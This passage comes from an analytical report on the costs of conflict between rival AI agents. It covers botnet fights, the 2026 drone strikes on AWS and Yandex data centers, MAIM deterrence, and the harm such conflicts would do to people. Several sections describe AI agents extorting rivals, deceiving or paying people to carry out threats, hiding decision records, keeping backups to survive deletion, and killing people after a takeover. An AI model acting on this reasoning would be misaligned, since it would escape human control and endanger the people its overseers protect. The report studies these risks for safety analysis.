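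The proofs show that particular programs built from these libraries cannot crash or make certain memory errors, which attackers often exploit to take control of a machine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points (places where a test program feeds data into a library) and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They also assume a simplified model of the processor and the operating system. The libraries may have other bugs.

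Claude found some of those bugs during this work. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, says the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that earlier automated testing had missed. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

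Even if a system's software has no bugs, an attacker can get in with a stolen password or through a badly chosen access setting. AI can also help find mistakes in how a system is set up. In a two-week project, AISI used several advanced models to look for such mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and its staff fixed several real problems. An agent could repeat a search like that every day, though this would take computing power that it could otherwise use for its goals.

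No public test has yet pitted two equally skilled advanced AIs against each other in a network that both can change. Proofs might eventually give the defender a lasting advantage in the software they cover, but 123 libraries are a small part of the software a data center runs. A later section covers how the balance shifts as both sides invest more.

### Malware that fights over machines

Criminals have for years used programs that compete for control of other people's computers. The best-documented cases involve botnets, networks of infected devices that one operator controls remotely. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes malware that infected routers, cameras and video recorders, mostly by trying common default passwords. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Its operators used them to flood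 websites with traffic until they stopped working.

After someone published Mirai's source code in September 2016, rival operators released dozens of variants. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate clusters of control infrastructure. When a copy of Mirai infected a device, it shut down competing malware, including other versions of Mirai, and closed the remote-login services that a rival could use to get in.

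Hajime, a botnet from the same period, infected many of the same kinds of device. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) found that it blocked several entry routes as soon as it infected a device, presumably to keep other malware out. At its largest it had about 95,000 active devices. By the time of the study, its operator had used it only to spread further and had never attacked anyone with it.

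These programs used almost no resources to evict a rival. The attacker ran a short routine that removed the rival's program from the device, and the device kept working. In the bargaining model, d and the spending on each fight were both close to zero.

An attacker could lose control of a device just as easily. The device's owner could remove Mirai by restarting the device, after which any botnet could infect it. The median Hajime infection lasted about five hours, which Herwig and colleagues take as a sign that devices often restarted and were reinfected.

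Winning control of a machine is worth less if the winner soon loses it again. Suppose a machine will work for five years, and each attempt to seize it costs a thousandth of a percent of its total value. That cost is negligible if the winner keeps the machine. But if control changes hands every five hours, each seizure costs almost 9 percent of what the five hours of use are worth. The 8,760 seizures over five years would use up the same share of the machine's total value. Attacks that each cost little can therefore add up to a costly war, so C in the model should include the whole series.

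A botnet's size could also change quickly. In March 2018, when Hajime's operator added a new router exploit from leaked CIA hacking tools, the number of active devices doubled almost immediately. Any agreement based on the botnets' earlier sizes would then have been out of date.

The two studies describe evictions, blocked entry routes and reinfection, but no settlement in which operators divided the devices between them. The low cost of fighting only partly explains this. The operators were also anonymous criminals, with no court to enforce a deal. And once the Mirai code was public, newcomers could join at any time, so an operator who settled with one rival would soon have lost the same devices to another.

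Hajime also shows why a peaceful operator may be hard to believe. Its author left a message on infected devices claiming to be a "white hat", a hacker who tries to make systems safer. The security company Symantec confirmed that the message came from the author and that Hajime did improve the devices' security. But the program kept its own hidden way into the devices, and its author could have turned them into a weapon at any time by sending new instructions. A rival would have had to trust the author not to do this.

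Operators of malware that mines cryptocurrency would have a stronger motive to remove rival malware, since mining uses all the processing power available. Two mining programs on one machine slow each other down, whereas a program that only occasionally sends traffic can share a camera without much loss.

Strategic agents would differ from these botnets in ways that probably make settlement easier. Mirai's copies followed fixed rules and couldn't negotiate, so only their human operators could have bargained. Digital agents could contact each other, compare strengths and propose a division of the machines. There might also be a few large rivals instead of dozens of anonymous ones. The agents would depend on the hardware they were fighting over and have reason to guard it, while most owners of infected cameras didn't know there was a fight. The botnets show that programs can fight over machines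 without damaging them, but they are weak evidence about whether agents able to make a deal would fail to reach one.

### When a disabled rival can recover

A cyberattack costs least when it ends quickly and leaves the hardware intact. The attacker must get into nearly all of its rival's machines before the rival reacts, and the attacker or an ally must control the sites that house them. If the rival has no copies elsewhere, it then cannot continue the fight. C would be little more than the attacker's computing bill, the defender's spending during the fight and the cost of leaving machines idle for a few days.

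A rival that keeps copies of itself elsewhere is much harder to defeat this way. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and deleting each backup, independently of the others. It destroys all of them 59 percent of the time if there are 5, but only 12 percent if there are 20. Backups on the same network are not independent, because one break-in may reach them all. A copy on a disconnected disk is safer, though someone has to reconnect it before the rival can run again from that copy.

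The surviving copy also needs a machine to run on, and cheap hacking helps it get one. An agent that has lost almost everything could rent computing power or persuade a human ally to provide it. If it once owned $10 million of hardware and had only $10,000 left, it could still pay for about 60 attacks at the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins. The low cost of hacking therefore tempts agents to attack, but it also lets a badly weakened rival strike back.

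An attacker should count the risk of retaliation as a cost. In the earlier example with a stake of 100 and a bargaining range from 59 to 61, suppose A's attack leaves a 30 percent chance that B will recover enough to destroy 20 worth of A's hardware. A's expected cost rises by 6, from 1 to 7, and the range widens to between 53 and 61. Expecting retaliation therefore makes peace more attractive to A and worsens the terms it can demand, even if the retaliation never happens.

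To retaliate, B must know who attacked it, which is easy with one rival and harder with many. Attackers can also build on each other's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by exploiting the progress a different model had already made in breaking into a system. A third agent could enter through the hole that A had left, and B might then blame A for both attacks. A third agent may also already be inside the machines that the winner captures.

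Recovery is easiest for a victim that still controls the buildings that house its computers. Whatever the attacker did over the network, the victim's staff or robots can disconnect the machines, erase them and reinstall the software from a clean copy. The attacker then has to break in again, probably through a different flaw, because the victim has now seen the first one. A victim without physical access depends on whoever has it, which in most data centers today is a human company. That company could restore the victim, keep the attacker running or switch both off.

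## Destroying data centers and their power supply

A drone or missile strike can disable a data center's machines, but it doesn't give them to the attacker. It therefore adds more to C than a break-in that leaves the hardware running. How much more depends on which parts the strike hits, how long they take to replace and how much computing power is in one place. Iran and Ukraine each struck large commercial data centers in 2026, and those strikes provide some evidence on each point.

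### What a data center needs

An AI data center is a building that holds thousands of chips in racks of servers. The chips need electric power, which normally reaches the site through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. The chips turn almost all of that power into heat, so they also need cooling. Network links connect them to each other and to the outside world. Losing power, cooling, or the network links stops useful work.

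A repair crew can often fix a cut cable within days, but a site without a spare large transformer may wait many months for a new one because manufacturers usually build them to order. After the October strikes on the Russian internet company Yandex, an industry source said new equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

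Advanced AI chips can take even longer to replace. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. Replacing them is unusually hard in Russia because American export controls bar Nvidia from selling them there. But two AI systems at war could face a similar shortage if both needed new chips at once, or if the fighting also damaged the chip factories.

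A fire can ruin machines that the flames never reach. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which fans draw in through filters. According to Meduza, these fans can also draw in soot after a strike. The carbon in soot conducts electricity, so particles can bridge the closely spaced lines on a circuit board and cause short circuits. Smoke can also corrode the metal. Liquid cooling gives better protection, but Yandex had only begun to introduce it that summer. An attacker that hopes to use the chips later therefore has a reason to hit the substation instead of the building.

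### How concentrated the largest sites are

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the computing equipment at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee could draw 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 was then the largest AI data center in operation. By December it had grown to 1,246 megawatts, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, which listed Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. The report also said Elon Musk had stated that Colossus 2's power capacity would double in about 30 days.

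One attack on a site of this size could threaten a great deal of capital. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates for the whole Colossus campus in Memphis: 1.29 gigawatts, 670,000 AI chips and $48.7 billion of investment. The investment works out to about $38 million per megawatt.

The world's computing power as a whole is more spread out. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of just over 60 very large AI data centers running or under construction in July 2026. Together they had the capacity of about 12 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 27 percent of the world's AI computing power. An attacker that destroyed them all would leave nearly three quarters of the total. A single agent, however, might run mostly at one or two sites and lose almost all of its computing power in one night.

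An agent is harder to disable if its computing capacity is spread across many smaller sites. One of China's largest AI data centers has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier 2026). An agent would need about 14 such sites to match Colossus 2, and a rival would have to hit all 14 to do as much damage as destroying Colossus 2.

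### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers in geographic regions. Each region has several availability zones of one or more data centers, which AWS keeps separate so that a failure in one zone does not spread to the others.

Iran began striking targets in the Gulf in early March 2026, in retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign. Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and AWS's whole Bahrain region went offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that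 by April 30, AWS had warned that repairs would take several months and had stopped billing customers in both regions.

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, this time with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes the claim to Iranian state-linked media.

On September 15, six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Work on the other two zones continued. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, by which time the region could have been completely offline for about nine months. AWS has not disclosed how much data its customers lost, but it says most of them had already moved their work elsewhere.

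### The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

In October, Ukrainian drones struck three of Yandex's six data centers in four nights. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the attacks retaliation for Russian strikes, which had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in September.

| Night | Site | Effect on the site | AI supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7–8 | Sasovo | fire, complete shutdown | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
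| October 8–9 | Kaluga | several modules out of service | none |
| October 10–11 | Vladimir | complete shutdown | Galushkin |

After the first strike, the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal. That figure reflects how much of the network outsiders could reach, so it is only a rough guide to how much computing power Yandex had lost. Yandex said it had finished moving work to its other sites but did not say how much it had moved. It also warned that customers might be unable to start new machines (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*).

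Ukraine's strikes on three Yandex data centers interrupted services across Russia, even though the sites' combined capacity was about 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's (Antoniuk (2026), *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). The largest site, Kaluga, had a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The third strike, on Vladimir, also damaged electricity substations, regional authorities told reporters (Kanchwala (2026), *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*).

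Reports conflict on what happened to the AI supercomputers. In mid-October, four specialists told the science outlet T-invariant that Yandex's computing capacity must have been seriously damaged, largely because air cooling spreads soot. On October 26, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)). Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses, but its statement is more recent and it owns the machines. Even by its account, all three were out of use for at least two weeks.

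In November, Yandex said it had restored 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud and could not recover the rest. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes.

### Lost capacity and the limits of spare sites

In both campaigns, customers with usable copies away from the damaged machines kept their data. Yandex said those who used its backup tools lost nothing. A digital agent with backups outside the affected region would probably also have survived either campaign, but would have struggled to find new machines. After the third strike, Yandex had no spare capacity left and told customers to arrange some with three competitors. Suppliers expected the shortage to raise the price of servers and cloud services, so an agent replacing lost machines would have had to outbid thousands of companies.

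Yandex had prepared for a smaller loss by regularly practicing shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. If the six sites were equal in size, the company would have to keep a sixth of its capacity idle to survive the loss of one, and half to survive the loss of three. Few companies would pay for that much idle capacity, and an agent that did would lose half its output in peacetime to guard against a war that might not happen.

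Engineers usually need to plan for only a few sites failing at once, because accidents at separate sites are mostly independent. If each site has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, three particular sites fail in the same month about once in a million months. An enemy that chooses its targets can make them fail together. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone design could withstand. Keeping machines in distant regions would help against an attacker with short-range drones, but less against a rival that could reach every region.

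### The cost of weapons and the cost of damage

Neither Yandex nor Amazon appears to have published a total for the damage. Yandex said the attacks had made its results harder to predict and withdrew its forecasts for 2026, which had included adjusted operating earnings of about 350 billion rubles (roughly $4 billion) (Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026)). At the price per megawatt of the Colossus campus, the three sites would have cost about $4.3 billion. The damage was probably far smaller, because ordinary cloud servers cost much less than AI chips and much of the equipment survived.

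The prices of the weapons are also uncertain, but a rough calculation suggests they may hardly matter. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. That is the cost of a quarter of a megawatt of the Colossus campus, or 0.02 percent of the whole. If the drones permanently disabled even 1 percent of the campus, the damage would be nearly 50 times the cost of the attack. So in a physical fight over AI hardware, the price of the attack would add very little to C, which would consist almost entirely of destruction and lost time.

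Protection can be much more expensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that burying a very large data center would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Some governments are considering it anyway. The UAE has revised its plans for AI data centers since Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*), and it may build underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Ukraine is moving some of its equipment below ground or abroad.

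### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of data centers could keep the peace between states. They expect that major powers would sabotage a rival's project before it could gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rival with such a system could dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to seek a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

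The sabotage could take increasingly drastic forms:

1. spying on the project's staff, devices and buildings
2. secretly degrading its training runs or making its chips fail more often
3. openly attacking its data centers or power plants over a network
4. striking them physically
5. attacking many data centers, or threatening things that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. They want states to agree in advance on what each step means, build large data centers away from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial services. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

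The 2026 strikes support one premise of this argument. The paper said that above-ground data centers could not be defended against hypersonic missiles, and drones turned out to be enough. The strikes are weaker evidence that attacks can stop an AI project. If Yandex's account is right, Ukraine hit the sites of all three of the company's supercomputers but interrupted their work for only a few weeks.

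One objection to MAIM is that a state may not know when a rival's project has become dangerous, especially if the progress comes from better software rather than a visible new building. Hendrycks and colleagues propose combining espionage with inspections, possibly by AI systems that would examine a site and report only whether it complied with the rules. They admit that such inspectors are still speculative.

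Sabotage is also limited because it destroys machines more easily than knowledge. A project with copies of its model and code elsewhere can resume once it finds new chips. Hendrycks and colleagues still consider a delay useful, because they see the standoff as temporary and want states to use it to agree on ways to check each other's projects. But a state that can only delay a rival has to keep sabotaging it, and each attack risks spreading the conflict.

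The threat may also be hard to believe, because a government might hesitate to bomb a data center in a country with nuclear weapons. Less drastic forms of sabotage reduce this problem, since a spoiled training run may leave no clear sign of an attack. But deterrence works only if the rival knows what would happen to its project, and a state that reveals how it would break in allows the rival to fix the vulnerability.

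How certain the sabotage has to be depends on what the project is worth. Suppose success would be worth G to a state, the project costs K, and a rival will wreck it with probability m. The state loses by starting if (1 − m)G < K, which means

m > 1 − K/G.

To deter a project whose success is worth ten times the cost, the rival must have a more than 90 percent chance of wrecking it. If success is worth 100 times the cost, that chance must exceed 99 percent. Deterrence is therefore hardest when the winner gets almost everything, which is the case that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

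### Whether AI systems could deter each other this way

Two digital agents could similarly threaten to destroy hardware the other already holds. Suppose A has 80 units out of 100 and B has 20. Neither can capture anything, but each can destroy half of what the other has. A fight would leave A with 40 units and B with 10, so C is 50. Both prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 90 units to fighting. The present division is within that range, so neither would choose to fight rather than keep what it has.

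The threat that protects the present division can also shift it in B's favor. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, A ends up with 65 units and B with 35. B gains 15 units because A has four times as much to lose. An agent with little hardware could therefore use the same weapons for extortion, and one with a few enormous data centers would be an attractive target.

The threat of destroying data centers could also deter an AI from capturing them. If A took over B's machines through a network, B could still send drones to destroy the buildings, and A might be left with wreckage even if the cyberattack itself took almost no resources. This threat works only if B's weapons and at least one running copy of B survive the takeover. As with the self-destruction described earlier, B could make the threat more believable by automating it, but this would risk starting a war by mistake.

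For now, AI systems would find it hard to destroy data centers with physical weapons, because people control nearly all drones and missiles and the factories that make them. An AI system without robots of its own would have to get people to carry out its threats by persuading, paying or deceiving them. It might instead threaten a rival's cooling and power through cyberattacks, which it can launch from any machine it runs on, but these usually do less lasting damage than physical attacks.

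If two agents rent machines in the same building, neither can bomb the other's without losing its own. Deliberately sharing sites would therefore give both a reason not to attack physically, although it might make hacking easier. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to put data centers in remote places, which keeps people out of danger but also gives an attacker less to lose.

The exchange between Russia and Ukraine shows that the ability to retaliate does not always deter attacks. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in September, and Ukraine hit Yandex within weeks. But the two countries had been at war for years, and Russia may have doubted that Ukraine could or would respond in this way. The case is therefore weak evidence about rivals that are still at peace and have made their threats clear.

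### An estimate of C for a physical fight

Suppose two agents hold equal amounts of computing power, and the stake is all the computing the two could do over the next H years. A fight puts a share s of each side's machines out of use for T years, after which both are back at full strength. As long as T is no greater than H, the total cost of fighting is

C = s × T / H.

Half a year is a reasonable value for T, since it was the estimated wait for Yandex's equipment. Two years could represent a longer wait for scarce AI chips. If each side loses half its machines, C as a percentage of the stake is:

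| How far ahead the agents look | Six-month loss | Two-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25 | 50 |
| 4 years | 6.25 | 25 |
| 20 years | 1.25 | 5 |
| 100 years | 0.25 | 1 |

A six-month loss removes the same number of machine-hours in every row, but the prize is larger for agents that look further ahead. In Powell's version of the model, with p = 0.6, agents that look one year ahead would accept any share for A between 45 and 70 to avoid the loss. Agents that look 20 years ahead would accept only shares between about 59.3 and 60.5.

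The same thing happens if the agents have no fixed horizon but value the future less the further away it is. With a discount rate of r per year and no end date,

C = s(1 − e^(−rT)).

If half the machines are lost for six months, C is about 20 percent at a discount rate of 100 percent a year, 2.4 percent at a rate of 10 percent, and 0.25 percent at a rate of 1 percent. Patience usually helps rivals cooperate, but here a more patient AI system would see a short war as less of a loss.

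These figures leave out the price of new chips. Suppose chips last four years and the destroyed ones had two years left. Replacing them six months later means buying new ones a year and a half early, which wastes about 38 percent of their price. If half of an agent's chips are destroyed, the waste is about 19 percent of the price of a full set. The agent would buy five full sets over 20 years, so the waste is just under 4 percent of its spending on chips in that time.

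The estimate also assumes that losing half the machines halves the value of the work, but an agent would stop its least useful work first. If the value of the work grew with the square root of the number of machines, losing half of them would reduce that value by only 29 percent, and the figures in the table would fall by about two fifths. But a task that needs all the machines at once might stop completely.

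Growth could make the loss much larger. If the agents use their hardware to build more and double it every year, as in the earlier example of delay, losing half of it sets each agent back a year. C is then 50 percent over any period in which growth continues throughout. If growth instead stops at some limit after 20 years, the loss over a century is a little more than 1 percent.

The table covers a single exchange of strikes, but attacks can be repeated. Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone a month after the first attack, before AWS had repaired the damage. If two agents kept hitting each other's sites as fast as the sites could be rebuilt, half their capacity would be out of use for the whole war, and an endless war would cost 50 percent of the stake however far ahead the agents look. For agents that look far ahead, the expected length of the war therefore matters much more than the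 damage from the first strikes.

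## Harm to humans as a cost the fighters may ignore

The estimate of C for a physical fight counted only the computing that the two agents would lose. People could also lose electricity, medical care or their lives. C includes these losses only if they take away something that one of the agents values, so C can be small even when a conflict is catastrophic for people.

### How a fight would reach people

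Digital agents share power lines, networks and buildings with the rest of society. A strike on the substation that feeds a data center can black out nearby homes. A cloud site that hosts an agent may also run a bank's payments, a hospital's records or a railway's schedules. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex disrupted services across Russia for this reason. An agent might also attack such systems on purpose, for instance to stop its rival from paying for electricity.

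Goldstein points out that data centers may be in cities, where an attack on them could kill many civilians. Biological weapons might not work on AI systems, which would put humans at a disadvantage in a war against AI. In a war between two AI systems, either could then use such a weapon against its rival's human staff without endangering itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that handing decisions to advanced agents could make conflicts faster as well as larger, which might leave people little time to escape.

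Estimates of how much a large cyberattack could cost society vary widely. Studies commissioned by the insurance market Lloyd's of London put the cost of a blackout across the northeastern United States at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, and the cost of an attack on the global financial system at $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, doubts such figures. The costliest of the 24 major cyber incidents since 1998 listed in that article did about $73 billion of damage in 2025 dollars. But a war between AI systems could hit power, payments and communications together and continue during the repairs, which would make past incidents a poor guide.

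### NotPetya

The best-documented cyberattack that spread to bystanders is NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine on June 27, 2017. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how the attackers had planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian companies used for tax reporting. From there the malware spread by itself with two tools. One was EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked that April. The other, Mimikatz, extracts passwords from a computer's memory. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, but NotPetya could take passwords from an unpatched machine and use them to enter patched ones.

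NotPetya encrypted its victims' data and demanded $300 to unlock it. The demand was a disguise, because the attackers had kept no record of the keys. According to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, the attackers designed the malware to spread only through internal networks, probably to keep it on target. But it spread around the world through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine.

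The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. This took ten days, during which its staff handled about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. A port run entirely by software might have no staff who could do that. The drug company Merck stopped production and had to borrow HPV vaccine from the US emergency stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Shops in Kyiv turned off their digital tills, Reuters (2018) reported, and the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl went offline.

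NotPetya also reached Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports that Heritage Valley lost the computer systems it used for surgery, heart care and medical imaging for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month.

The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion, from the US government. Johansmeyer prefers it to a RAND study's range of $3 billion to $57 billion and notes that the remaining estimates lie between $8 billion and $10 billion. That agreement is weaker than it looks, since the $8 billion figure was an offhand remark that Johansmeyer had made at a workshop. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer divides the total among the victims roughly as follows:

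| Who bore the loss | Estimated loss | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, the attacker | $245 million | 2 percent |
| Ukraine, the target | up to $560 million | 6 percent |
| named companies from other countries | $4.3 billion | 43 percent |
| not assigned to anyone | $4.9 billion | 49 percent |

Ukraine had about 80 percent of the affected systems but, on these figures, bore only a small part of the cost. Bystanders bore between 43 and 92 percent of it, depending on who suffered the unassigned losses.

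Both national figures are uncertain. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traces the figure for Ukraine, half a percent of its GDP, to a finance minister's "boldest assumption". For the Russian figure, Johansmeyer assumes that the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank lost a fifth as much, relative to revenue, as Maersk and Merck did, because the two Russian companies kept their main operations running. Johansmeyer then scales that up to cover about 18 other Russian victims. Even three times the result would be less than 0.05 percent of Russia's GDP.

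NotPetya also harmed companies it never infected. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that the malware hit directly, with reported losses of about $1.8 billion. Those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much. The damage was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers and didn't measurably spread to the customers' own customers. The total loss to society may have been smaller, because competitors probably gained some of the lost sales.

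Johansmeyer concludes that the damage NotPetya did to Russia was too small to change its strategic calculations, and that fear of spillover should not hold states back from using cyberattacks as much as it does. By the same numbers, an attacker that considered only its own losses would have had almost no reason to build NotPetya more carefully, even though bystanders lost billions of dollars.

### Why the fighters spend too little on peace

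Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. To add it to the bargaining model, let h be the harm a fight does to people, as a share of the stake, and let w_A and w_B be the weights the two agents give that harm. An agent with a weight of 0 ignores the harm, and one with a weight of 1 counts it as fully as its own losses. Both sides then prefer a settlement to a fight whenever

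p − c_A − w_A·h < x < p + c_B + w_B·h.

The fight costs everyone together C + h, but the range is only C + (w_A + w_B)h wide.

Suppose the stake is 100, p is 0.6, fighting costs each agent 1 and a fight would do 200 worth of harm to people. If neither agent cares about that harm, it doesn't affect the range of settlements both prefer to fighting, which runs from 59 to 61. But suppose that reaching a settlement requires inspections that cost the agents 5 in total. Avoiding the fight would save them only 2, so they fight, and the combined loss to agents and people is 202.

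People could offer the missing 3, which would be an excellent bargain if they had the resources and could enforce the deal. But once the agents knew that people would pay for peace, they could threaten to fight unless they were paid again.

In a functioning legal system, liability makes those who cause harm pay for it, and regulation limits what they may do in the first place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability for the actions of AI agents works only if someone can trace the harm to a particular actor, which requires a record of the agents' decisions. Agents at war would have a strong incentive to hide or falsify such records. Even an accurate record would help little if no court could make the agents pay.

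### Agents that need people or fear them

An agent that needs human labor would count some of the harm to people as its own loss. Data centers, power plants and chip factories still depend on human staff. Suppose people's work accounts for 40 percent of what the contested hardware produces, and a fight would kill or drive away half of those workers. The fight would then destroy an extra 20 percent of that output. If automation reduced people's contribution to 2 percent, the same harm to workers would destroy only 1 percent.

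The agents' dependence on human labor also protects only the people whose work they need. A fight that spared the engineers at a power plant but closed every hospital in the region might do the agents very little harm. An agent might even target its rival's workers, because killing them would hurt the rival. If both agents rely on the same workers, such as those at a shared chip supplier, each has a reason to spare them.

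Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they would lose more trade with people in a war. This too would help less as automation grew.

People can also deter harm if the agents fear their response, which could include cutting off an agent's power, destroying its data centers or helping its rival. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions that AI systems might avoid killing people to keep human allies during a transitional period. But that motive would disappear once the systems no longer needed allies.

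The threat people pose can also make them targets. According to the same notes, an AI that had seized only part of the world's power might kill most people because they still threatened it slightly. Levin disagrees about the number of deaths, partly because humans would fight back, and expects either relatively few or outright extinction. Both arguments are speculative, but they suggest that the threat of retaliation protects people best when an attacker cannot eliminate it with a first strike.

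The response to NotPetya was slow even though the attacker was a known state. The White House took almost eight months to blame the Russian military publicly, and when it did, it promised "international consequences". American prosecutors charged six Russian officers more than two years after that, but all six lived in Russia. Two warring AI systems could each blame the other for harm to people, and the people might not know which one to punish.

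### When one agent cares about people

Redwood Research's notes argue that even a very slight concern for people could lead an AI to keep them alive after a takeover. Doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The notes give a rough guess of about 85 percent for the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. But according to the notes, a slight motive may not be enough when several AI systems are racing to expand and cannot coordinate.

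An agent gives up far more by pausing to protect people when it is racing a rival. Suppose two equally strong agents double their hardware every year, and one of them pauses for a month. As in the earlier example of delay, it then has about 6 percent less hardware than its rival. If an agent's chance of winning a fight equals its share of their combined hardware, the pause lowers that chance from 50 to 48.6 percent. The agent loses about 1.4 percent of the stake, more than ten million times the billionth that a single AI would give up, so it would need to care about people much more to accept the loss.

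An agent that does care that much is in a weaker bargaining position. Suppose that in the earlier example A gives the harm to people a weight of 0.1 and B ignores it. A's cost of fighting rises from 1 to 21, so the bargaining range runs from 39 to 61 instead of 59 to 61. If the two split the gains from peace equally, A's share falls from 60 to 50. If B can make a single final demand, A keeps about 39. A is as likely to win a war as before, but it gets less because it wants to avoid the harm to people.

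B can exploit this by putting more people in danger, such as by moving its machines next to a hospital. If the harm from a fight doubles from 200 to 400, A's share under an equal split falls from 50 to 40. A can also make people safer, by giving hospitals their own generators or moving people away from data centers. If this halves the original harm to 100, A's share rises to 55. An agent that cares about people would therefore have a selfish reason to pay for civil defense.

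The disadvantage disappears if both agents care equally about harm to humans. With a weight of 0.1 on each side, the range runs from 39 to 81 and its middle is 60 again. This leaves much more room for a peaceful settlement, and neither side gets a worse deal as a result.

Developers may be tempted to hide an agent's concern for people or remove it through training, as they may be with its caution. But an agent that really ignored people would accept a war that killed them. Over many disputes, the agents that care least could also gain the most hardware, and with it more influence over later conflicts. B can also misjudge how much A cares and demand too much, which a later section examines.

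### The missing limits on war

Even enemies that fail to avoid a war often limit it. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a coordination game. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Both prefer a limited war, but with these numbers, each side should limit the war only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one half.

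The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies solve this problem with focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to recognize. These can include a coastline, the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Such limits hold more easily if a side can respond to a violation in kind. For example, a state has a reason to spare enemy cities if its own are at risk.

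Goldstein thinks many of these limits would be missing in a war between humans and AI. An AI system might have no civilians or cities of its own for humans to spare in exchange, and any copy of it might be able to fight. Distance normally makes an enemy's territory harder to attack and control, but it would offer less protection in such a war.

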